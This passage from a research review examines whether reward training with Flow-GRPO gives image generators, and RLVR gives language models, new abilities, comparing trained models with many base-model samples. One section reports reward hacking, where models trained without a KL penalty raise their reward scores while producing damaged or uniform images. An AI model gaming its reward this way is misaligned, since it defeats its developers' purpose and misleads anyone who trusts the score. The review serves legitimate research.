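min( ρA, clip(ρ)A ) − β × KL(new model ‖ original model),

where clip(ρ) keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. For a good image, nothing more is gained by raising ρ above 1 + ε. For a bad one, nothing more is gained by lowering it below 1 − ε. Clipping limits how far one batch of pictures can move the network, while the KL penalty limits how far it drifts from the original over the whole of training. For a flow model, the penalty at each step is proportional to the squared difference between the directions that the two networks predict.

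Every step that led to an image gets the same A, although the early steps set the layout and the late ones only fill in detail. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes several later methods that divide the credit more finely. DenseGRPO, for example, predicts the finished image at each step, scores the prediction, and credits the step with the change in score.

### One algorithm, three rewards

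Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the model. For the first, they generated prompts from GenEval's templates, excluding the test prompts, and based the reward on GenEval's checking program. The model's overall GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, its position score from 0.24 to 0.99, and its counting score from 0.50 to 0.95. Because the same program supplied both the reward and the test result, some of the gain could come from fitting the program's errors. But the model's position score also rose, from 0.29 to 0.54, on T2I-CompBench++, which tests quite different objects and relations.

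The second version learned to draw signs with given wording. The reward was

1 − (character edits needed to correct the text) / (characters requested),

with a minimum of zero. A sign that reads "HELO" instead of "HELLO" needs one edit and scores 0.8. Accuracy on new prompts rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

The third version used PickScore as its reward, and its average PickScore rose from 21.72 to 23.31. If two images differ by that much, PickScore's formula gives an 83% chance that a user would choose the higher-scoring one.

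Between these runs, the researchers changed the prompts, the reward and the strength of the penalty, but not the algorithm. They also tried other update rules on both the GenEval and PickScore tasks, including fine-tuning on the best image of each group and applying DPO to the best and the worst, but Flow-GRPO did best on both. Whether developers are training for taste or correctness therefore shows in the reward rather than the training method. It shows only partly when the reward comes from preference labels, since PickScore also measures accuracy to some extent. The GenEval reward did not measure taste, but training on it raised the average ImageReward score on unrelated prompts from 0.87 to 1.03. Part of that rise is probably because ImageReward also measures how well an image matches its prompt.

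### When the score rises and the pictures get worse

Reward hacking means raising the reward in ways that defeat its purpose. To measure it, Liu and colleagues repeated each run without the KL penalty, generated pictures for the DrawBench prompts, and rated them with several automatic measures. One, DeQA, uses a vision-language model to score how much distortion and damaged texture spoil a picture.

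| Version of the model | Score on the task it trained for | Image quality (DeQA) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | GenEval 0.63, lettering 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval, with penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Lettering, no penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Lettering, with penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
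| PickScore, with penalty | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

The two GenEval runs reached the same score, but without the penalty, image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77. GenEval's program only checks for the right objects in the right places and colours, so a picture's score doesn't drop if it is ugly or damaged in other ways. With the penalty, the model kept nearly all of its image quality but took longer to train. Liu and colleagues found that the penalty and early stopping are not interchangeable, since the penalised model eventually reached the same high reward. They still saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

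With PickScore as the reward, the quality scores in the table did not fall even without the penalty, but the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave almost the same image. A later section examines this loss of variety. Liu and colleagues suspect that the scores held up because the quality measures overlap with PickScore. Such overlap makes hacking harder to detect for a taste reward than for a correctness reward, because a reward and checks that come from similar human judgements are likely to miss the same flaws.

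New human judgements are a better check. In the ImageReward study, Xu and colleagues tested RAFT, a method that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own highest-scoring pictures. Evaluators preferred RAFT's pictures to the original model's 49.9% of the time after one round of training, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, but they did not report whether the reward score kept rising. The result is therefore evidence that training on a reward model's choices can make pictures worse, but it does not establish reward hacking.

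### Combining several rewards

A second reward can penalise damage that the first does not measure. Liu, He and Li count more than 200 papers that followed Flow-GRPO, and training with several rewards at once has become common.

Simply adding the scores together can give one reward far more influence than the developers intended. Suppose three images score 5, 6 and 7 for beauty on a ten-point scale, and 1, 1 and 0 for matching the prompt. The totals are 6, 7 and 7, so the prettiest image ties for first place despite being wrong. A method called Multi-GRPO compares each reward with its group average separately, then combines the results:

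A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

With equal weights, the three images now score about −0.5, 0.7 and −0.2, and the second image, which is correct and fairly attractive, scores clearly highest. Developers still have to decide how much beauty should make up for a mistake when they choose the weights.

*JoyAI-Image* follows Flow-GRPO and keeps its KL penalty. Its developers generate a group of images for each of a wide range of prompts, and score them with two reward models, one for beauty and one for how well the image matches the prompt. They write that the combination improves both, but their benchmark tables compare only the finished model with its rivals, so the effect of the two rewards can't be separated from that of pretraining and fine-tuning, or from each other.

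## Does reward training give image models new abilities?

Flow-GRPO training raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95. Because that score counts single attempts, the increase could reflect either a new ability or an old one made more reliable. Three studies from November 2026 tried to determine which by giving the base model (the model before reward training) many attempts at each prompt.

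*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) measures the smallest number of images the base model must generate for a picker's choice among them to be correct as often as a single image from the trained model. A low number, or exchange rate, would mean that users could get most of what the training added by drawing a few extra images. If no practical number is enough, the training did something that repeated sampling cannot replace.

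### How the comparison worked

The test had 398 prompts, none from the training set. There were 258 prompts for harder combinations of objects that the GenEval detector can recognise, such as three books and four bottles. The other 140 used everyday objects that it cannot recognise, such as a crown to the right of a sunflower. All the prompts followed GenEval's wording, which may give the trained model an advantage because its training prompts also followed that wording.

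Both models generated 32 images per prompt from the same starting noise. On the 156 hard prompts, where either model succeeded four times or fewer, both generated another 96 images.

Two programs judged the images, and an image counted as correct only if it passed both. One was a vision-language model that answered separate questions about objects, counts, colours and positions. The other combined an object detector with GenEval's rules and its CLIP colour classifier. The practical picker was a different vision-language model, with 8 billion parameters, that answered a single yes-or-no question about whether the image matched the prompt. For comparison, Bhatnagar also calculated the results of a perfect picker, which finds an image that passes both judges whenever there is one.

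Before generating any test images, Bhatnagar wrote a plan that fixed the picker, the number of base images (16) and one primary test. The plan was a time-stamped file in a private repository, which is harder for outsiders to check than a public registry. Three people who were not authors also labelled images, without knowing which model had made them. In one check, two of them labelled the same 100 images and agreed on 98.

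### One trained image against several base images

With one image per prompt, the base model was correct on 41.2% of the prompts and the trained model on 68.0%. If a perfect picker always chose a correct image when there was one, the base model needed about 7.5 images per prompt (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0) to match the trained model's accuracy with one.

No perfect picker exists, and the primary test used a practical one. It chose from 16 base images per prompt, and its choice was correct for 58.8% of the prompts. A single image from the trained model was correct more often, by 9.3 points before rounding, with an interval of 5.7 to 12.8 points that excludes zero. Drawing 32 base images raised the picker's figure only to 60.3%. At least one of the 16 images was correct for 75.6% of the prompts, so the picker often chose an incorrect image when a correct one was available.

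People saw a smaller gap, accepting 70.4% of the picker's choices and 75.9% of the trained model's images, a difference of 5.5 points. Bhatnagar added this check after seeing the two judges disagree, then repeated it on a new random draw with a plan fixed in advance and found a gap of 6.5 points.

Generating sixteen images and picking one took 16.4 times as much computing time as generating a single image with the trained model. The Flow-GRPO developers put the training at about 2,000 GPU-hours. Using the trained model instead of picking from sixteen images would save that much computing time after about 267,000 prompts.

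### Prompts that ask for a position

These averages combine two very different results. The table shows, in percentage points, how far the chosen base image was ahead of (+) or behind (−) one trained image when people judged both.

| Who picked, and from how many base images | All 398 prompts | 319 prompts without a position | 79 prompts with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical picker, 16 | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
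| Practical picker, 16 (repeat) | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| Larger picker (38 billion parameters), 16 | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| Perfect picker, using the two judges, 8 | −9.3 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| Perfect picker, using the two judges, 32 | −4.8 | +4.1 | −40.5 |
| A person, 8 | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

For prompts that didn't specify a position, the base model matched or beat the trained model in every row. A person found a correct image among the base model's first three for 76.2% of these prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 75.9%. For prompts that specified a position, a person found a correct image among eight from the base model only 51.9% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92.4% of the time.

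The person saw the base model's images one at a time and stopped at the first that seemed right. The base model therefore had up to eight chances to benefit from a labelling mistake, while the trained model had only one. The figure of three images may be too low as a result, but the gap on positions is more convincing because it appeared despite the base model's advantage.

The overall result depends heavily on the share of prompts that ask for a position. In this test about a fifth did, close to the share in GenEval. Given the figures in the table's first row, the trained model would be about 17 points ahead if half the prompts asked for a position.

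Training did not work well on every kind of hard prompt. When a prompt asked for specific numbers of two kinds of object, such as four handbags and four bowls, the judges passed 9.9% of single base images and 16.1% of trained ones. When the practical picker chose from 16 base images, 35.4% of its choices passed, and people confirmed that it did better than the trained model. Bhatnagar notes that the training prompts asked for a count of only one kind of object, but did not test whether this explained the trained model's result.

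Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, also found that results for position differed from those for other skills in the same trained model. They generated 32 images for each of GenEval's 553 prompts and required the exact number of each object. The table gives success rates as percentages, and its last column shows how many base-model images a perfect picker would need to choose from to match one image from the trained model.

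| Skill | One base image | At least one success in 32 base images | One trained image | Base images needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 84 | 100 | 98 | 4 |
| Two objects | 50 | 99 | 95 | 10 |
| Counting | 55 | 99 | 94 | 8 |
| Colours | 71 | 96 | 89 | 5 |
| Colours matched to two objects | 37 | 90 | 79 | 8 |
| Position | 16 | 69 | 94 | more than 128 |
| All prompts | 51 | 92 | 91 | 31 |

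The overall figure of 31 does not describe any of the six skills. On the first four, the base model had so little room to improve when given 32 attempts that the test could hardly have shown a new ability.

### Prompts that only the trained model solved

Bhatnagar looked for prompts that one model solved at least once in up to 128 tries and the other never did. After checks by hand, the trained model alone solved 20 and the base model alone solved 3. A second labeller disagreed about five prompts, mostly over how to read a colour. After the labellers agreed on written rules, the counts were 20 for the trained model and 5 for the base model.

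The base model then had 1,024 tries at each of the 20 prompts and solved ten of them at least once. On those ten, the training had made a very rare success more common. Of the ten prompts it never solved, eight combined a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza. Training may have had the same effect on these ten, because a model with a success rate of almost 0.3% could still fail all 1,024 tries.

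Solving a prompt once in 128 tries also requires only a low success rate. Training multiplied the odds of success by about six on average in this study, which would raise a rate of 0.29% to 1.7%. The trained model would then have an 89% chance of at least one success in 128 tries. The list of 20 prompts is therefore weak evidence of new abilities on its own.

The trained model's success rate is more informative. Zhang and Liu found eleven position prompts that the base model never solved in 128 attempts but the trained model solved 92% of the time. No success in 128 attempts puts the base model's success rate below about 2.3%, so the odds of success must have risen roughly 480-fold or more.

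Even when the base model drew both objects for these prompts, it rarely arranged them as requested. For "a dog right of a tie", it usually drew a dog wearing a tie. Across the 31 position prompts that it never solved in its first 32 attempts, it drew both objects in 28% of 128 images, but arranged them correctly in only 5% of those. The trained model arranged them correctly in 98% of the images where it drew both. It typically placed them apart on a plain background.

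### Testing the reweighting formula

If reward training only reweighted the base model's images in the ideal way, the log-odds of success would rise by the same amount on every prompt. Bhatnagar found an average rise of 1.80, which multiplies the odds by about six. But the rise varied widely between prompts, and sampling noise could not explain 69% of that variation. The rise tended to be larger on prompts where the base model was weaker.

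Adding 1.80 to every prompt's log-odds predicts that the trained model will succeed 61.5% of the time, but the observed rate is 68.0%. Part of this 6.5-point shortfall arises because the averaging gave more weight to prompts where the change could be measured precisely. The same method fell short by 1.7 points even in simulations where every prompt's log-odds shifted by the same amount. A different fitting method gives a shift of 2.35 and matches 68.0% by construction. The scatter between prompts is therefore better evidence against a uniform shift than the error in the average success rate. Mroueh's formula for GRPO, in which the shift depends on the current success rate, fitted worse and predicted 49.9%.

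Success improved much more on some types of prompt than on others. According to the judges, average success on position prompts rose from 16.1% to 78.0%, which multiplied the odds of success by about 18. On prompts that specified counts for two kinds of object, it rose from 9.9% to 16.1%, which less than doubled the odds.

Unlike ideal training, Flow-GRPO applies its penalty at each denoising step, gives partial credit, and stops before reaching the best solution. The mismatch shows that one uniform shift describes this model poorly, but it does not disprove the formula.

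To study the same issue, Zhang and Liu grouped prompts by how often the base model had solved them in 32 attempts. The table shows how often the trained model succeeded in each group.

| Base successes in 32 attempts | Trained model, position prompts | Trained model, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 31% |
| 1–2 | 91% | 44% |
| 3–8 | 97% | 82% |
| 9–16 | 95% | 93% |

Prompts for the other skills that were harder before training generally stayed harder, but for positions, a prompt's difficulty before training made almost no difference to its difficulty afterward. The result for positions is difficult to explain if training only made each prompt's own rare successes more common.

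### How success can spread between prompts

Zhang and Liu attribute the gain on positions to the parameters that all prompts share. Suppose the base model often ignores the words "left of" and "right of". Each time it happens to get an arrangement right, the reward strengthens whatever made the network follow those words, and this can help on prompts where it has never succeeded. Isolated misreadings don't improve in this way. For example, the base model drew "a purple bear" as a toy, which the detector labels "teddy bear", and the trained model still drew a toy.

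Their training runs give some support to this account. Zhang and Liu trained the base model only on position prompts, using 60 of the 80 objects that the detector knows, then tested prompts that the base model had never solved in 32 attempts. After 26,000 training images, the trained model succeeded on these only 3% to 4% of the time. After 78,000, it succeeded 45% of the time if both objects had appeared in training and 14% if neither had. Another 17,000 images brought no improvement. The result comes from a single run and two groups of only 13 and 17 prompts, but it suggests that the model first learned to place particular objects and only slowly extended this to others.

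The public Flow-GRPO model got further. Bhatnagar's test included 19 position prompts with objects that the reward's detector could not recognise, so training could not have rewarded the model for placing them correctly. According to the judges, success on these prompts rose from 22.0% to 92.4%, and people accepted about nine in ten of the trained model's images. Nineteen prompts are not many, but a rise this large suggests that the model learned something general about arranging objects.

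The trained model's gains probably come mostly from the start of denoising. For 33 prompts with large gains, Bhatnagar had one model begin each picture and the other finish it. When the trained model took the first 8 of the 40 steps and the base model took the rest, 89% of the gain remained. In the reverse order, only 30% remained. The early steps set the layout, so this is consistent with a change in how the model arranges a scene. There was also no sign that training mainly repaired pictures that were almost right. When the base model failed, one judge's score for its image did not predict whether the other judge would rate the trained model's image from the same starting noise a success.

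Whether this counts as creating a capability depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed. In Zhang and Liu's test, the base model solved 69% of position prompts within 32 attempts and 89% within 128, so someone willing to sort through 128 pictures could get most of these scenes without reward training. With eight attempts, Bhatnagar's labellers found a correct picture for only about half of the position prompts. For the rest, the trained model offered something the base model did not provide in practice.

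### Why the judges disagreed

On the primary test, the practical picker's choices scored 9.6 points lower than the trained model's images with the detector alone, which is close to the combined result. With the vision-language judge alone, they scored 2.0 points higher. People's labels showed that the detector and the judge made different kinds of mistakes.

The detector rejected too many correct base images. In the first human check, it passed 89.7% of the correct trained images but only 78.9% of the correct base images that the picker had chosen. Most of the difference came from prompts with colours. The detector used the same colour classifier as the reward, so training could have taught the model to produce colours that this classifier recognises. The difference shrank but did not disappear when Bhatnagar substituted a classifier trained elsewhere. Training may have favoured colours that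 are easy for any colour classifier to recognise, but nobody has tested this.

The vision-language judge accepted 34.7% of the picker's wrong base images, compared with 18.8% of the trained model's wrong images. The picker, a model similar to the judge, had chosen each base image from 16 candidates, so the remaining mistakes were likely to be ones that such models fail to detect. A judge four times as large and one from another family had the same problem. A judge that is accurate on random images may therefore not be accurate on images that a picker has selected.

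Zhang and Liu had no human labels and relied on GenEval's detector, which had also supplied the training reward. In Bhatnagar's human checks, automated judges built on this detector wrongly rejected many more correct images from the base model than from the trained one. This probably affects the results for matching colours to objects the most. On these prompts, the trained model led the picker's choices by about 21 points when scored by Bhatnagar's two judges, but by between zero and seven points when scored by people. People and judges largely agreed on prompts about positions.

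*Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (2026) reports a similar problem with counting. On 2,280 images, an automatic judge's average score could match people's even though the two disagreed about individual images. The judge's reliability also varied with the model that made the images, so the choice of judge can affect which model appears better.

### When both models get many attempts

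The comparisons so far gave the trained model one attempt and the base model several. In *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, Wang and Ying (2026) gave both models 128 attempts at each prompt and picked the best image using the test's own score. They used the harder prompts of GenEval 2 to test Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and versions of it trained with four reinforcement learning methods, including Flow-GRPO.

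All four trained versions scored higher than the base model with one image, but fell behind it with enough images. The public Flow-GRPO model averaged 0.235 with one image, against 0.180 for the base model. The two were about level at 32 images (0.566 and 0.568), and the base model led at 128 (0.685 to 0.666). On the most complex prompts, with nine or ten parts, training made little difference to scores with one image, and every trained version was behind the base model at 128.

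Wang and Ying explain the reversal by dividing each prompt's images into ordinary ones and the best few. Training had improved the ordinary images but made the rarest good ones worse or less common, and best-of-N depends more on the best few as N grows. The cause seems to be that the objective rewards each image separately. They changed only this part of Flow-GRPO, rewarding an image for raising the best score in groups of up to 16. The trained model then stayed ahead of the base model at every N up to 128, where it scored 0.700.

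Bhatnagar saw no such reversal. When a perfect picker chose the best image from each model, the trained model's lead shrank from 26.8 points with one image to 11.8 with 32, and on the hard prompts it was still 14.1 points ahead with 128. The prompts may explain the difference, since GenEval 2 prompts include verbs and up to ten parts, while Bhatnagar's stayed close to the training templates. Wang and Ying also used a score that gives partial credit, so their reversal does not necessarily mean that the base model produced more images that were fully correct. The reversal persisted when one vision-language model picked the images and another scored them, but people did not check the results.

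The reversal also occurred only on prompts that combine several objects and properties. Versions trained to draw lettering had a lead that shrank but never disappeared. Versions trained on PickScore, which predicts people's preferences, kept a roughly constant lead on a different preference score, even at 128 images.

### Other models and training runs

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It shows that reward training can do more than a modest number of extra samples, at least for positions, but not how common this is. Bhatnagar found similar results on the same prompts with FLUX.1-dev, a model from another developer. Training raised its success rate with one image from 46.0% to 70.3%, and a perfect picker needed about 6.4 images from the base model to match one from the trained model. Most of the gap again came from position prompts, although only the automatic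 judges assessed these images. Wang and Ying also found their reversal in BAGEL, a model that handles both text and images. At 64 images, the base version scored 0.717 and the trained version 0.689.

These experiments cannot separate the effect of the kind of skill from the effect of the amount of practice. Position prompts made up 41% of the samples in Flow-GRPO's training set, and position was also where the base model had the most room to improve. Counting made up 29%, but the base model could already solve nearly every GenEval counting prompt within 32 attempts. Training several copies of one model with different shares of position prompts would show how much the practice mattered. Repeating the comparison on a base model that already handles positions well would show whether the large gap comes from reward training in general or from a weakness of the models tested so far.

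## Does post-training give language models new abilities?

Experiments on image models depend on judges that can misread a picture. Language models' answers to mathematics, code and puzzle problems are easier to score, because an ordinary program can check them. Researchers still disagree about how much post-training adds to what a base model can do. They first argued about training on instructions and preferences, and later about reinforcement learning.

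### Instruction training and surface changes

In OpenAI's 2022 tests, people preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion. The smaller model is very unlikely to have stored more knowledge than GPT-3, and its training even lowered its scores on some standard benchmarks, so people probably preferred its answers because it did what they asked.

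*LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) found that 1,000 well-chosen examples were enough to make a base model follow instructions well. It proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pre-training" and that alignment then teaches it which of its possible formats to use with people. The hypothesis was hard to test because nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats" precisely.

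Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, defined a surface change as one that can be made in a language model's final layer alone. The inner layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, and the final layer turns that list into a score for every possible next token. The researchers froze the inner layers of the base versions of Meta's Llama 2 and trained only the final layer to imitate the token probabilities of Llama 2's chat version, which had gone through full alignment training. The new layer could change which words the model chose but not how it processed the text before them.

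The table shows percentages for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. It also includes base models trained in LIMA's way.

| Version of Llama 2 | School maths, correct (7B / 13B) | Truthful and informative answers (7B / 13B) | Unsafe answers to harmful requests (7B / 13B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7 / 6.6 | 34 / 23 | 66 / 80 |
| Base, trained in LIMA's way | 5.8 / 11.4 | 42 / 51 | 84 / 82 |
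| Base with a new final layer | 14.0 / 22.6 | 66 / 55 | 0 / 0 |
| Chat version | 23.0 / 32.4 | 68 / 71 | 0 / 0 |

The new final layer reproduced all of the safety gain, 78% of the truthfulness gain, and 58% of the mathematics gain. LIMA-style training made the models answer harmful requests slightly more often. A model that follows instructions more readily will also follow harmful ones unless it is trained to refuse them.

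One problem shows how a change of wording can improve a model's mathematics. The task was to find the total cost of three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new final layer, the model began "To find the total cost" and correctly worked out $204, $160 and $330, but gave their sum as $894. The chat version got the right answer, $694. The base model's inner layers could already do the multiplications, and the new opening words led the model to do them.

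Changes to the inner layers can also make a model use an ability it already had. This test can therefore identify some cases of elicitation, but it cannot show that the gains the final layer could not reproduce are new abilities.

### The shortest program that adapts a model

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, gave the hypothesis a definition that does not depend on any part of the network. For them, a task is a set of inputs, with a probability for each, and a rule for scoring the outputs. Its complexity is

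C(T, δ) = length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T.

If the program can also use a model with parameters θ, the complexity becomes

C(T, δ | θ) = length in bits of the shortest such program, not counting θ.

The information a pretrained model contains about a task is the difference in length between the shortest program that can do the task alone and the shortest program that can do it with the model's help. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis says that many useful tasks can be done by a short program with the help of a pretrained model, but not by any short program alone.

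No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so any working program gives only an upper limit on the shortest length. The researchers built three kinds of program. Some put a few examples, and sometimes an explanation of the task, into the model's prompt. Others contained training examples and fine-tuned the model on them before answering. The rest stored values for a small set of parameters added to the model. The researchers compressed the text with the model itself. A passage that the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so text it predicts well takes little space. Standard Python libraries did not count towards a program's length.

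The experiments used SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion. The tasks were school mathematics from GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that software can check. After pretraining on terabytes of data, but before adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of about 545 bytes (4,358 bits) raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes, the size of an ordinary picture, raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. For translation, a 499-byte program raised the 7-billion-parameter model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

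To see what post-training changes, Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurements on models with random, pretrained, and post-trained parameters. No program they tried got the random version of Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% on mathematics, but the pretrained version reached 67.6% with a program of about 625 kilobytes. Pretrained SmolLM3 needed about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model, to reach its best score. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference because the parameters already contained most of what the long programs had supplied.

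Post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. The models' post-training included the training data for both tests, which may explain some of the increase. But the higher scores do not fit the idea that post-training only makes existing performance easier to reach, unless there are shorter or better programs for the pretrained model that nobody has found.

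Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this definition to answer some earlier critics. Raghavendra and colleagues in 2024, and Lambert in 2025, took the hypothesis to mean that a little fine-tuning should bring a model to its best performance, and objected that performance often keeps improving with much more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the amount of information needed depends on the target score, so a few kilobytes may be enough to reach 70%, while reaching 95% may take far more. They also reject the final-layer test of Chen and colleagues, because an ability stored deeper in the network can be just as easy to bring out. In their own comparison, training only the output layer produced neither short programs nor high accuracy.

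However, program length measures information, not computation. The rules of Go and a learning algorithm fit into a short program, and running it for long enough can turn a network with random parameters into an expert player. A short program therefore shows that the model needed little outside information, but not that it already had the ability. This distinction matters little for a 545-byte program that raises a score at once, but a great deal for reinforcement learning, where a right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit per attempt and training can involve millions of attempts.

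### What many attempts showed about reinforcement learning

Programs that learned Go by playing themselves discovered strategies that no person had taught them. Many researchers expected reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to similarly help language models discover new reasoning strategies. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts.

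For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and six sets of problems from school to competition level. On every set, the base models caught up with their trained versions after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, one of the harder sets, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem. The pattern was the same in programming and in mathematics with diagrams, although those comparisons mostly started from models that already had some instruction training.

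The models also solved mostly the same problems before and after training. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one block of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model had solved 19 of those.

To see how this develops, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The scores are percentages.

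| Steps of training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled the success rate and hardly changed how many problems the model could solve in 256 attempts (pass@256). The next 300 steps added little to the success rate, and the model could no longer solve about 4% of the problems in 256 attempts. Five other algorithms gave similar results, with pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7%.

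*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked only at the problems that training had fixed. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, the trained model solved 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. It succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts, so these were easy cases for it.

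*Distillation*, which means fine-tuning a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, had a different effect. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The distilled version scored well above the base model at every k they tested. In Li and Liu's terms, it had received information from outside its accessible support.

### Gains that an average can hide

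A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model could not solve at the start. Standard RLVR made a noticeable share of them solvable, but it made a larger number of other problems unsolvable, so average pass@256 fell. When training used only initially unsolved problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Continued training on problems the model could already solve appears to have caused much of the loss.

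*Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) reports a matching result from nine training runs, one for each combination of problem difficulty (easy, medium or hard) and number of attempts per problem (4, 8 or 16). More attempts lowered pass@256 when the training problems were easy and raised it when they were hard. Extra attempts at a hard problem are more likely to include a rare success to learn from, whereas on an easy problem they mostly repeat solutions that already work.

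Longer training might also add abilities that the few hundred steps in Yue and colleagues' runs did not. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that models given prolonged reinforcement learning found reasoning strategies that their base models did not reach even with extensive sampling. This conflicts with the table above, where more steps reduced the range of problems the model could solve. Duration alone probably does not explain the difference, because extra steps eventually stop helping. *BroRL* (2025) started from a model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. Continuing the same training brought small gains and then losses, but sampling more attempts per problem improved the model further.

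### Starting earlier in pretraining

Public base models have usually seen a lot of mathematics, which makes it hard to know what reinforcement learning added. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by pretraining their own model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. They saved copies during pretraining and applied reinforcement learning to some directly and to others after supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions.

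Direct reinforcement learning on a copy that had seen only 4 billion tokens raised its success rate on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% and also substantially raised pass@32, although some runs on early copies failed to improve. When supervised fine-tuning came first, it greatly raised pass@32, and the reinforcement learning that followed raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues attribute this narrowing to the earlier fine-tuning, not to reinforcement learning itself. The fine-tuned model has already been trained on solutions to the same questions, so reinforcement learning is less likely to produce new ones.

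This explanation does not account for Yue and colleagues' results in mathematics, since they also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, and the base models still overtook the trained ones. One likely reason for the difference is that Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, while many of Yue and colleagues' curves crossed later. A higher pass@32 can come from reweighting alone. The other likely reason is that a model with so little pretraining has much more left to learn.

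Bansal and colleagues' harder test supports the second reason. On MATH, a set of competition problems, direct reinforcement learning was less effective. A model four times as large scored higher but did not gain more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining increased the gain considerably, so what the model had learned beforehand mattered more than its size.

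### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether a model that has two skills can learn to combine them. They invented a task that could not have appeared in the pretraining data, using 25 functions that change a string of letters and have meaningless names such as func_16. For example, if one function removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string, applying them in that order to "tiheass" gives "tiheas" and then "saehit".

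The researchers first taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct each function separately. They showed it the definitions, collected its correct answers, and fine-tuned it on those answers with the definitions removed, so it had to remember what each function name meant. They then gave it problems without the definitions and rewarded it only for a correct final string. They used some of the functions in this second stage and kept the others for testing.

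After practice on single functions, the model had about 90% accuracy on single functions, under 25% on pairs, and almost zero on longer chains. Practice on pairs raised its accuracy on chains of three from about 5% to about 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%, although its training had never included a chain longer than two. When Yuan and colleagues instead repeatedly fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers to the same pairs, its accuracy on chains of three never exceeded 2.6%.

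More attempts did not close the gap on long chains. On chains of five, the model trained on both single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024. On single functions and pairs, the gap shrank with more attempts, as it had in Yue and colleagues' experiments. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems could therefore hide a gain on the hard ones, an effect Yuan and colleagues call the "reranking illusion".

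The model's mistakes also changed. Before reinforcement learning, in more than half of its wrong answers on chains of three functions, the model ignored the combination, for instance by applying only one function. Afterwards, it never made this mistake, and most of its errors came from getting a single function wrong.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that already knew the basic steps of Countdown solved 17% of puzzles with three numbers. After it practised combining string functions, it solved 35%, without any reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model that had the string training but had not learned those basic steps failed completely.

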